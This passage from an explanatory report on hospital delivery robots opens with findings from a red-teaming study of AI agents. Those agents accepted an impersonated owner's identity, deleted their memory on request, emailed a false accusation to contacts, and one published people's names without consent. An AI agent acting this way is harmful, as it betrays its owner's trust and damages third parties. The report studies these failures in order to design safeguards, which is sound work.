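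An owner can normally read and correct an agent's notes, but this note contained only a link, so it would have looked the same after someone edited the linked text. The hospital's robot should store a person's exact words, with the time and the speaker's name or role, and never a link to something an outsider can edit.

Many attacks failed. One agent rejected instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails. Two of them rejected a message from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking one of those accounts, which the impostor would have controlled if it were true.

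A single refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent named Ash noticed when a researcher took its owner's display name in a channel where the researcher and Ash had already talked. When the researcher used the same name in a new private channel, Ash accepted it and deleted its memory files on request.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist. They looked for individual weaknesses and did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate from their cases how often such failures happen.

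They trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is dealing with and who else its actions may affect. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. A language model also receives its owner's orders and a stranger's remarks as the same kind of text, so the researchers doubt this weakness can be fully fixed. The hospital should therefore put important checks outside the model. For example, the lock on the robot's drawers can require a staff badge, whatever a visitor has told the robot.

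Visitors could still leave notes, such as the request to keep away from room 12. A stranger's note could make the robot quieter or slower in one place until the end of the day, with a nurse asked to confirm anything longer. These notes also need a limit, because a prankster could otherwise slow the robot in every corridor.

The agents also passed on warnings about people. One told another that a researcher's requests to move files looked like manipulation, and the second agent said it would stop complying. That was useful, but in a later test a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave Ash a false accusation against an invented person, and Ash emailed it to its contacts. If the hospital robot flags a visitor as a problem, the warning should go to a member of staff who can check it, not to other robots.

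### Stepping in front of a car that always stops

People on the street can exploit an agent without saying anything to it. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car that reliably stops removes most of that risk, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" if the car has room to brake (Millard-Ball, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016).

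Suppose that stepping out saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, and that a collision is as bad for them as losing a million seconds. If p is the probability that the car fails to stop, the average gain from stepping out, in seconds, is

20 × (1 − p) − 1,000,000 × p

With a driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times, the result is about −80, so the pedestrian waits. With a car that fails once in 10 million times, it is about +19.9, so the pedestrian steps out.

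Whether it is a problem that pedestrians make self-driving cars wait depends on whose time matters, and an elderly person who crosses slowly in front of a stopped car is hardly abusing it. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could protect traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or could create more streets for pedestrians. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* warns that exploitation will slow the spread of robotaxis and so make cities less safe. It also imagines residents welcoming the change because elderly people no longer have to rush across the road.

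There is fairly consistent evidence that drivers take advantage of cautious cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around a driverless car. The experimenters attributed this to the car's defensive driving. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), human drivers accelerated earlier at an intersection when the automated car yielded, and gave way when it did not.

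Findings on pedestrians are more mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes one study in which most people stepped out without hesitation in front of an apparently driverless car, and another that found no discernible difference from ordinary cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people, in which those who thought a vehicle was driverless were less likely to cross.

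Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested people against a real vehicle that did not always give way. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could cut its power. Whenever it was on course to meet a pedestrian, its software chose at random between keeping its speed and slowing down, with probabilities from a model of the game of chicken. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, and pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without one.

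People in the experiment behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. That would be absurd in traffic, but it made sense next to a very slow vehicle with a person ready to stop it. The result may be a better guide to how healthy adults will treat a slow delivery robot than to how they will treat a car.

Waymo's cars are not a clean test of Millard-Ball's prediction because they do not always yield. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that a journalist recorded the cars failing to stop for him more than a dozen times in one week. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, the cars take into account whether people seem about to cross or are just milling around. The cars could therefore yield more often to people who stride out than to people who hesitate at the kerb.

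Waymo has since made its cars less cautious. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Waymo manager said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian said a car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. This may suit an alert adult, but some people cannot respond to an assertive car. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a two-year-old who fell in a crosswalk as a Waymo approached. The car stopped within 13 feet of her, and Waymo said it would not have hit her.

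### Children who blocked a robot

Some people block a robot for fun. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a 2015 study in which Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot around a shopping centre in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to move, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Groups of children without adults repeatedly blocked it, and some went on to kick and punch it.

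The researchers built a statistical model of when the robot was likely to be abused, based on how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult might intervene. This reduced abuse in the shopping centre.

The robot managed this without pushing past anyone, but height is a poor way to identify threats in a hospital. Someone in a wheelchair usually sits below 1.4 metres, so the robot might treat her as a threat and drive away. The robot would also lead the children to adults who had not agreed to supervise them.

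In a related study, the researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had abused the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed what they did. Half thought they were causing the robot stress or pain, so crying out might not have made them stop. They might have found it less interesting to abuse a robot that stopped, stayed silent and alerted staff.

### What blocking teaches people and robots

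People learn that blocking works if the hospital robot gives way to everyone who blocks it, but if it learns to push through, it deters the most cautious people first.

Suppose stepping in front of the robot saves anyone 10 seconds if it gives way. For a healthy visitor, a bump is as bad as losing a minute. It could make the patient with the drip stand fall, which she considers as bad as losing 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. If the robot fails to give way 1% of the time, the visitor still gains 9.3 seconds on average by stepping out, while the patient loses about 990. The robot would have to keep going more than one time in seven to deter the visitor, but only more than about once in 10,000 times to deter the patient.

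A robot can also learn to push through without anyone intending it. Suppose its software scores waiting at a corner as 0.60 and driving on as 0.40. Three times in one afternoon, children stand in front of the robot while it waits. The robot makes no progress, so the software scores each wait as 0 and moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards it:

0.60 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.31

The robot is now more likely to keep driving, and the next person at the corner may be the patient. A collision sensor would still stop the robot before it hit her, but the robot might come close enough to frighten her.

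The company can prevent this by not letting blocked encounters lower the score for waiting. The robot may then learn to wait too long, standing in a busy corridor while the nurse waits for her dressings. Stopping can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a study of airport cleaning robots, discusses a "halting problem", in which a robot's sudden stop leaves people unsure whether to go or wait, so they stop too.

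A time limit would help with both problems. After 20 seconds, say, the robot could signal that it is backing up, then take another route or call staff. If this is a fixed rule outside the learned policy, someone who blocks the robot can still delay it, but cannot teach it to be more aggressive towards the next person.

### Extra room for unpredictable people

The robot could also be more careful around particular people without becoming timid around everyone. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, made three changes to an existing navigation program, each building on the one before:

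1. They added random movements to the simulated pedestrians used in training, and gradually increased the randomness.
2. They trained a network to estimate how far each pedestrian's movement departs from what the program expects. The estimate, ρ, is 0 for a fully predictable person and rises with unpredictability.
3. They penalised the robot for coming closer to a person than 0.2 + ρ metres.

The robot therefore tries to stay 0.2 metres from a predictable person and 0.7 metres from someone whose ρ is 0.5. The researchers tested each version in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians, many of whom moved in ways that were not in the program's training.

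| Version | Total collisions | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 153 | 26% | 74% |
| With random movements in training | 39 | 13% | 85% |
| With estimates of unpredictability as well | 84 | 20% | 75% |
| With adjustable distances as well | 28 | 11% | 87% |

Collisions fell by 82% overall, with almost no change in travel time. Most of the improvement came from training with less predictable pedestrians. The estimates helped only once the robot also had a reason to keep its distance. The share of runs with any collision fell by only a little over half, because some runs with the original program included several collisions.

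The adjustable distance still seems worthwhile, because in another test, robots that kept a larger fixed distance from everyone often ran out of time. With an adjustable distance, the hospital robot could give the patient more room when she stops and starts, without moving slowly past every visitor.

But the simulated pedestrians did not learn from the robot. A real visitor might discover that zigzagging makes it back away. Millard-Ball predicted this kind of behaviour when he wrote that pedestrians would gain from acting unpredictably. Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that extra distance is less useful in tight spaces. In a narrow corridor, the robot would have to slow down or wait.

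The estimate measures unusual movement, not hostility. The hospital should use it only to decide how much room to give someone at that moment. If the software kept a record of "unpredictable" people, it would probably list many patients with walking difficulties as troublemakers.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

Some people obstruct an agent because they object to its presence. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars run by Cruise and Waymo by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group behind the campaign, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the companies' expansion.

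Its complaints had some basis. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that complaints about road disruption had accumulated for months, including dozens from emergency responders about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. Cruise expanded anyway. When one of its cars later failed to yield to a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles limited how many cars Cruise could operate. Such complaints have continued. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

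A state commission did hear hours of public comment in August 2023 before it approved the expansion of paid rides over the objections of city officials. But the city could not refuse the expansion, and residents who walked past the cars every day could comment but had no vote on whether the cars should be there.

The cones activists used to stop driverless cars can be seen as protest because they targeted the companies, carried a public demand and were easy to remove. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, which is what the activists were worried about. Nobody had chosen the activists to speak for other residents, some of whom may have wanted more driverless cars, including people who cannot drive. If placing a cone could settle the matter, any small group could veto the cars.

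Other people have exploited the same weakness with no such cause. KQED reported that two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stopped for them as it should, which left her unable to get away. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd cheering as men climbed on the cars, and quotes a worry that people are teaching AI "that people are harmful". What the cars learn from this depends on what Waymo does with the recordings. It could use them to improve how the cars protect passengers without making the cars more aggressive towards pedestrians.

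### Telling protest from abuse

The hospital robot should stop, avoid touching anyone and contact a member of staff. It does not need to identify anyone's motive on the spot. If someone is in danger, such as a patient waiting for an urgent drug, staff should clear the way first, because a good reason for protesting does not justify delaying that patient's treatment.

Afterwards, staff can use these tests:

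- Who bears the cost? Protest usually targets whoever is responsible for the robot. Abuse often targets a person who depends on it or cannot get away from it.
- Is there a demand that someone could meet? A person who wants the robot out of the rehabilitation corridor has one. The men who stopped the Waymo also had a demand, so staff must consider whether it is a reasonable one.
- Has anyone complained before? Unanswered complaints make protest more likely, although patients may not have known where to complain.
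- Do unconnected people block the robot in the same place? If so, the route may be the problem.
- Does the obstruction stop when the robot gives no reaction? If so, it was probably play.

| Kind of obstruction | Example | Response | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical need | The porter needs the space for a bed | Give way and look for a better route | Staff may use it to improve the route |
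| Play | Children stand in front of the robot to see what it does | Stop quietly and call an adult | None |
| Taking advantage | A visitor always cuts in front to save time | Give way, and accept small delays | Must not make the robot more assertive |
| Abuse | Someone traps a person or damages the robot | Protect the person and call security | Use only to improve protection |
| Protest | Patients block the robot after their complaints go unanswered | Keep urgent deliveries moving, meet the patients and reply in writing | None until the hospital has answered the complaint |

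One incident can fit more than one row. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash had published six researchers' names without their consent, and one of them made a fair complaint. Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected each offer and made further, unfair demands. Ash eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people uninvolved in the dispute. The dispute ended when Ash's owner stepped in, and the hospital likewise needs someone with the authority to decide what remedy is enough.

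That person should not work for the robot company, which has an interest in calling every protest abuse. Suppose the cleaners leave a mop bucket in front of the robot every evening. The company's records show repeated obstruction, but a hospital manager finds that the robot has been driving across wet floors and that the cleaners have complained twice without an answer. The hospital could move the robot's evening round by half an hour. Training the robot to steer around the bucket would remove the obstruction, but the cleaners would still have to mop the floor again.

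## Checking whose reactions are missed or misread

The weights the panel approves apply only to reactions that reach the training program, and some people's reactions reach it much less often than others'. The cleaners who blocked the robot with a mop bucket left a record that a manager could look into, but a patient who turns back when she sees the robot leaves no record.

### Four stages and an effective weight

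A reaction has to pass four stages before it can change the robot's policy:

1. Presence: the person is somewhere the robot goes.
2. Detection: the software notices the person.
3. Expression: the person reacts in a way the software recognises.
4. Filtering: the defences against trolls and errors keep the reaction.

Suppose the robot gets in the way of visitors and of patients with walking aids equally often and equally badly. The software detects 95% of the visitors and recognises a reaction from 60% of those it detects. For the patients, the figures are 85% and 30%. Multiplying them gives each group's effective weight, the average share of a disturbed person's reaction that counts:

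visitors: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

patients: 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255

On paper everyone has a weight of 1, but a patient counts for less than half as much as a visitor.

The other two stages can widen the gap. If the filters keep 95% of the visitors' reactions and 70% of the patients', the weights fall to 0.54 and 0.18. If half the patients have also stopped using the corridor because of the robot, the average weight for all affected patients is 0.09, about a sixth of a visitor's, although nobody at the hospital or the company chose that number.

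### Weighting the missing reactions back in

The standard correction is inverse weighting, which divides each recorded reaction by the chance of recording it. With the original figures, a visitor's reaction counts 1.75 times (1 / 0.57) and a patient's counts 3.92 times (1 / 0.255). If the robot disturbs 200 people in each group, the software records about 114 visitors and 51 patients, and weighting brings both totals back to about 200.

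Weighting makes the totals noisier, because the number of reactions the software catches varies by chance and the weights magnify that variation. The corrected total would typically be off by about 12 for visitors and about 24 for patients. The weights also magnify mistakes. If the software wrongly flags 20 patients whom the robot had not disturbed, they count as 78. A prankster whom the software takes for a patient gets almost four times his normal influence, so any contribution cap should apply after the weighting.

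The hospital also has to know the rates. If the software really recognises only 20% of patients' reactions, it will record 34 of the 200 disturbed patients, and a weight of 3.92 will raise that count to only 133. If it recognises none, the count will be zero whatever the weight.

Weighting also cannot replace the reactions of people who have left. The patients who stopped coming are probably those who minded the robot most, so doubling the weight of the remaining patients' reactions would give more influence to those who mind it least.

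The software also needs data on who belongs to which group, which in a hospital can mean recording who is ill or disabled. Lena Fiedler, a researcher at the Berlin Ethics Lab, argues in *What's appropriate?!* that robots should not collect or analyse personal data to change how they treat individuals. She warns that tailoring behaviour to groups can turn into stereotyping, as when a robot speaks German to elderly women but defaults to English for a person of colour. But she rejects a single set of manners for everyone, because it would reflect the norms of whichever group its designers had in mind.

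The hospital could attach the weights to places instead of labelling individuals. Volunteers would help it measure the rates in the corridor where patients practise walking, and every reaction there would get the same weight. A healthy visitor's reactions would count too much there, but the company would not need a list of disabled people. Raising the low rates would be better still, since the software would catch more reactions and less correction would be needed.

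### People who are not there

Robots learn only about people who can reach the places where the robots drive. Zach Rash, the chief executive of the delivery company Coco, told Fortune (2026) that in the Abbot Kinney neighbourhood of Venice, California, 14-inch curbs and missing ramps create "islands" that wheelchair users can't reach. A robot that met no wheelchairs on such a block couldn't learn there how to give way to them, and a record without incidents wouldn't show how it would behave if the city built a ramp.

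Where companies operate also affects whose reactions they collect. According to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026), Coco and Serve Robotics ran about 100 robots in the city in February 2026, none of them on the South Side. If the companies later expand there with a policy trained elsewhere, the robots' behaviour will reflect the reactions of people in other neighbourhoods.

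### People the camera misses

Age makes a large difference to whether software detects someone. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. Annotators judged each pedestrian's apparent age and gender, and one set of images also had skin-tone labels. The table shows the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

| Group | All images | By day | At night |
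|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed significantly more children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children. Better detectors still had this problem. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the picture. Their sample included only 591 children, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

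The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in 2019 that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, though three of their detectors missed significantly more people with lighter skin, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. They note that the 2019 study used two detectors and one dataset, but their own skin-tone results also come from one dataset, with 789 darker-skinned people. A hospital can't conclude from either study that its own software is fair or biased in a particular direction.

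These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, because Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of leaving out people who looked very small or were largely hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors missed pedestrians significantly more often when any joint was out of sight or their legs were together. Detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. A patient pressed against the wall behind her drip stand, waiting for the robot to pass, could fit all three descriptions.

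There is less research on mobility aids. *Disability Representations* (2024) cites a study in which leading vision models detected disabled people less often than other people. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), every model recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones, although the test set had only 47 images of powered chairs. The models chose from a fixed list of types, and such models can mislabel an aid that isn't on their list with high confidence.

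*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection better suited to a hospital, with more than 17,000 images taken in hospitals and other indoor settings. It has classes for people in wheelchairs, people pushing them, and people with crutches or walking frames, but none for someone holding a drip stand.

A robot with a separate collision sensor may still stop for a person its camera software has missed. But if the training program records the corridor as empty, the robot gets no penalty for frightening that person. Better lighting might help, since the detectors in the table missed far fewer people by day, when the gap between children and adults was also slightly smaller.

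### Wheelchairs, scooters and sidewalk robots

Disabled people have reported dangerous encounters with delivery robots for years. Girma (2020) quotes a 2019 account by Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a powered wheelchair. Ackerman was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a Starship robot on the curb cut, the ramp she needed to get off the road. She forced her chair up the curb beside it, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. The measure that compares a robot's plan with a stopped robot would have given this robot a perfect score because it was standing still.

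Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, waited with her guide dog for a robot to notice her and move out of the way, but it stayed put. The dog sat down and she scratched his ears. Software looking for frowns or sidesteps would have missed the problem because she stayed calm and waited.

In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path and then stopped. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that he ran into it when he sped up to get around it. ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) quotes him telling the media company Storyful that it also backed into him. According to Serve, the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them instead put the robot in his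 path. Serve said the robot then sensed someone nearby and stopped completely, which the company considers its fail-safe state.

So the robot probably detected Chaney but failed to predict where he would go. Stopping is safe in front of someone who can halt in one step, but here it caused a collision with a scooter that was speeding up. Serve Robotics says publicly that its robots recognise wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and that they yield or pull off the sidewalk so nobody has to move for them. After the collision, it said it would make improvements. Serve wants its sidewalk and hospital robots to share data, so what it learns from cases like Chaney's could also matter to patients.

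Reports from 2026 show sidewalks becoming more crowded, but they include less about who is worse off as a result. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots clustered on a sidewalk at the end of August after what the company called a deployment error. The woman who filmed them was out for a run. In the WBEZ Chicago article, a mother describes getting a stroller, a dog and a child on a bike around the robots. Neither report mentions a wheelchair user, who would have had more trouble than a runner getting off the curb and around them. Perhaps no wheelchair user was there, or nobody asked one.

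### Reactions the software doesn't recognise

Even similar people vary greatly in how visibly they react. In the dance-teaching study by Hayes and colleagues, the participants were all native English speakers who had lived in the United States for about 25 years on average. The researchers counted about 32 visible responses per person, such as smiles, frowns and head movements. The most expressive person gave more than 77, while the three least expressive gave about a dozen or fewer, even though they noticed the robot's mistakes. A program that added up these responses would have given one person more than six times the influence of another.

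People also read emotions more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group, as Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) found by combining the results of many earlier studies. Software trained on faces from one country, with labels from annotators in the same country, could likewise read some patients more accurately than others. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues concluded from a review of the evidence that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that how they express anger varies substantially with culture and situation, and even from one occasion to the next.

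Autistic people may lose influence for a related reason. Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) combined studies of facial expressions in autism and found that autistic participants made expressions less often and for less time than others. Their expressions were no less intense, but observers judged them less accurate. Software that detects only long or typical expressions would therefore tend to miss an autistic visitor who is as upset as the person next to him.

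Hospitals also treat many people whose faces or bodies can't react in the expected way. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and a stroke can paralyse half of it. Measuring walking paths instead of facial expressions would help some of these patients but create a new bias, because a patient who can't step around the robot makes no detour to measure. The company could let people report a problem in several ways, so that no one depends on a single signal. For example, the physiotherapist could ask patients about the robot at the end of each session.

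### Complaints that get lost

Even a clear complaint can lose influence if whoever receives it discounts it. The filters described earlier do this by treating the patient's honest ratings as errors because healthy people disagree with them. The public can discount complaints too. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views, and some viewers accused him of staging the collision. A comment siding with the robot got more than 2,900 likes on a news channel's post, while a comment criticising companies' use of sidewalks got more than 7,300 on Chaney's own account. A system that learned from likes would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which page it used.

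Chaney also received death threats, which could discourage the next person from speaking up. He had asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. West Hollywood, where the collision happened, already had an official body for disabled residents. That autumn, city staff encouraged its members to raise concerns about the robot programme's expansion during public comment periods at other bodies' meetings, according to minutes of the West Hollywood Disabilities Advisory Board (2025). That gave the board no more formal power over the decision than any other speaker at those meetings.

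Counts of incidents depend heavily on who collects them. For 2025, Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents in Chicago over nearly 30,000 miles, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. By February 2026, a petition to pause the robots had gathered about 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked sidewalks through an optional form. Opponents of the robots ran the form, and its reports may include duplicates, minor annoyances or events from 2026. The companies have an interest in reporting few incidents. One man said he had tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches. A Serve representative said he had walked away with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him.

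A hospital that trained its robot on the company's incident log would wrongly conclude that almost nothing goes wrong. If it used the petition form, it would hear mostly from people who were already angry. The hospital needs a count that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to complain.

### How a burden can move to quieter people

A robot that learns from complaints can reduce them by disturbing people who complain less. Suppose 100 trips past the visitors' seats disturb 10 visitors, and 100 trips through the walking practice disturb 20 patients. With the effective weights of 0.57 and 0.255, the software records

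visitors' seats: 10 × 0.57 = 5.7

walking practice: 20 × 0.255 = 5.1

The robot therefore moves its trips to the walking practice. Recorded complaints fall by about a tenth, but the robot disturbs twice as many people. With these weights, it would disturb up to 2.2 patients to spare one visitor.

The change can then reinforce itself, making the company more confident in the wrong route with each round of learning. If half the patients stop practising there, the robot disturbs 10 patients instead of 20 and records about 2.6 complaints, so the route looks even better. Patients whose complaints changed nothing may also stop complaining.

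Good evidence supports parts of this loop. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) measured how quickly residents of New York and Chicago reported problems such as fallen trees and damaged streets. They used repeat reports of the same problem to separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others, and the differences correlated with income and other social characteristics. Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its reporting line in December 2025, and those complaints could have the same bias.

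Complaints can also keep robots out of a place. Alderman Daniel La Spata announced in February 2026 that neither company would expand further in Chicago's 1st Ward, after 83.7% of those who answered his survey strongly disagreed with expansion. But this was a politician responding to constituents, and WBEZ Chicago does not report that the robots went to a quieter ward instead. In simulation, SafeDQN moved its burden from one group of patients to another because its designers had weighted the groups' acuity differently, not because anyone had complained.

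None of these cases shows a robot learning from complaints and shifting its burden to other people as a result. The arithmetic gives a hospital good reason to guard against this loop, but the hospital shouldn't treat it as an established fact. It can easily test for the loop by counting disturbances as well as complaints after each update.

### Relearning a biased policy

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, proposed a way for a robot to detect and correct unfair behaviour after it has started work. They were worried about robots that learn to move by imitating people, because people discriminate and a robot could copy them. Their method has five steps:

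1. The robot keeps a log of what it did and what happened, including its distance from people, collisions, broken rules and how confident it was that it had identified a person.
2. A clustering program sorts the log into sets of similar experiences, without being told what to look for.
3. For each cluster k and each protected characteristic n, such as age or disability, the program calculates D, the strength of the connection between them.
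4. If D is above a threshold u chosen for that characteristic, the program raises an alarm or subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward.
5. The robot learns a new policy from the changed reward.

Hurtado and colleagues leave the formula for D open. A hospital could divide a group's share of a cluster of encounters by its share of all encounters. Suppose patients with walking aids account for 60% of a cluster in which the robot passed close and the person stopped, but 20% of all encounters. D would then be 60 / 20 = 3. With a threshold of 2, the program would penalise the robot for encounters of that kind.

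A connection between a person's group and a robot's behavior can be fair. Hurtado and colleagues accept that a robot may move more slowly near older adults, since there is a good reason for it. They object to differences without a good reason, and a person has to judge whether a difference has one.

In their hospital example, a robot delivers medicines. Trained on past records, it might learn that men tolerate pain better and so bring their medicine later, or that women put up with longer waits in emergency departments and so make them wait. Clustering the delivery times would reveal the pattern. The program would then lower the robot's reward unless the delay had a valid reason, such as another patient's more urgent need, and the robot would learn to prioritize patients by urgency instead.

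This approach works especially well for the patient behind the door. She never reacts to the robot, but the log records when her dressings arrived. The hospital can therefore use the log, rather than facial expressions, to discover that patients like her wait longer.

The penalty is much less effective for people who aren't in the log, such as those the robot doesn't detect and patients who have given up walking in the corridor. A robot can also avoid the penalty by slowing deliveries to the group it serves faster, so the hospital should check that nobody's wait gets longer without a reason. Hurtado and colleagues describe scenarios but no experiment, so it isn't yet clear how well the method works in practice.

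They also discuss a navigation model that shows how a reaction can pass all four stages and still change nothing. The model sets how much space the robot leaves around each person, partly by gender, and learns from people's emotions. But those emotions can change only the level of familiarity the robot assigns to each person. The rule about gender is fixed, so the robot never comes close to a woman, however clearly she shows that she would like it to. Designers need to check that people's reactions can change the part of the policy they object to.

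Other researchers have tried to build fairness in from the start. Claure and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that divides resources among human teammates and learns who uses them best. They required it to give each person at least a minimum share, and found that the fairness of the split affected people's trust in the robot. The hospital could instead set a maximum on the share of trips that pass any one group. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2024), by Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, surveys the field and classifies the sources of bias and the kinds of discrimination that can result. Fiedler describes a proposal by Zhu and colleagues to judge robots by whether they help people become, for example, healthier or more playful. By that standard, a robot that discourages a patient from walking has failed even if she never complains. Fiedler considers such approaches largely conceptual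 so far.

### An audit for the hospital

The hospital needs information that doesn't come through the robot's software. For a few hours on different days and nights, an observer could stand in the corridor and note everyone who passes, any visible mobility aid and whether the robot got in the way. A colleague could then ask people how the encounter went. The hospital can compare these notes with the robot's log to work out how often each group's reactions were missed or misread, then delete the notes about individuals.

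The audit should be large enough to find the gaps that matter. To compare two groups' detection rates, Li and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which estimates whether a difference could easily be due to chance. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For detection rates of 95% and 85%,

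n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 138

Detecting a gap half as large, between 95% and 90%, would take about 432 people per group. Detecting the gap in recognition between 60% and 30% takes only 40 per group, but they must be people the robot disturbed. If it disturbs one person in ten, the observer will have to watch about 400 people from each group to find them.

The 138 passes should come from different people, since repeated passes by one patient mostly show how well the software detects her. A ward with a dozen wheelchair users a month won't reach 138 soon. The company could combine results from several hospitals or pay volunteers with different mobility aids to take part in staged encounters. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) describes contacting disability organisations before launching in a new place, and such groups could help recruit volunteers. Until the sample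 is large enough, the hospital shouldn't take the lack of a significant difference as proof that the software treats people equally.

| What to check | What to measure for each group | What should stop learning |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Use of the corridor before and after the robot arrived, and reasons for staying away | Use falls, and people give the robot as the reason |
| Detection | Share of the people seen by the observer who appear in the log | The robot comes dangerously close to someone the software missed |
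| Expression | Share of disturbed people the software flagged, and share of undisturbed people it flagged by mistake | The software recognises almost nobody in one group |
| Filtering | Share of reactions discarded | The trusted group would have kept most of one group's discarded reactions |
| Burden | Close passes, blocked paths and late deliveries | Complaints fall after an update but disturbances don't |

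The hospital should also multiply each group's rates together and stop learning if any group's effective weight is below 80% of the highest group's. The threshold is adapted from the four-fifths rule in US anti-discrimination law, which compares how often different groups get a favourable outcome. The choice of 80% is a judgement, but it should apply to the product as well as to each stage. A group that does 90% as well as another at each of four stages would pass every separate check, but its effective weight would be 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the other group's. In the example at the start, the patients' effective weight is 45% of the highest group's.

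The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board (2026) recommended that providers of autonomous vehicles report disability-related grievances to the city every year. A yearly audit would be too slow for a robot whose policy changes every three months, so the hospital should repeat the main checks before each update.

The robot can keep making deliveries while its learning is switched off. It can go back to the last version that passed the audit, with its fixed limits in place, and stay out of any corridor where it has come dangerously close to someone. The company can switch learning back on once it has fixed the fault and the robot has passed a new audit with people who weren't in the first one.
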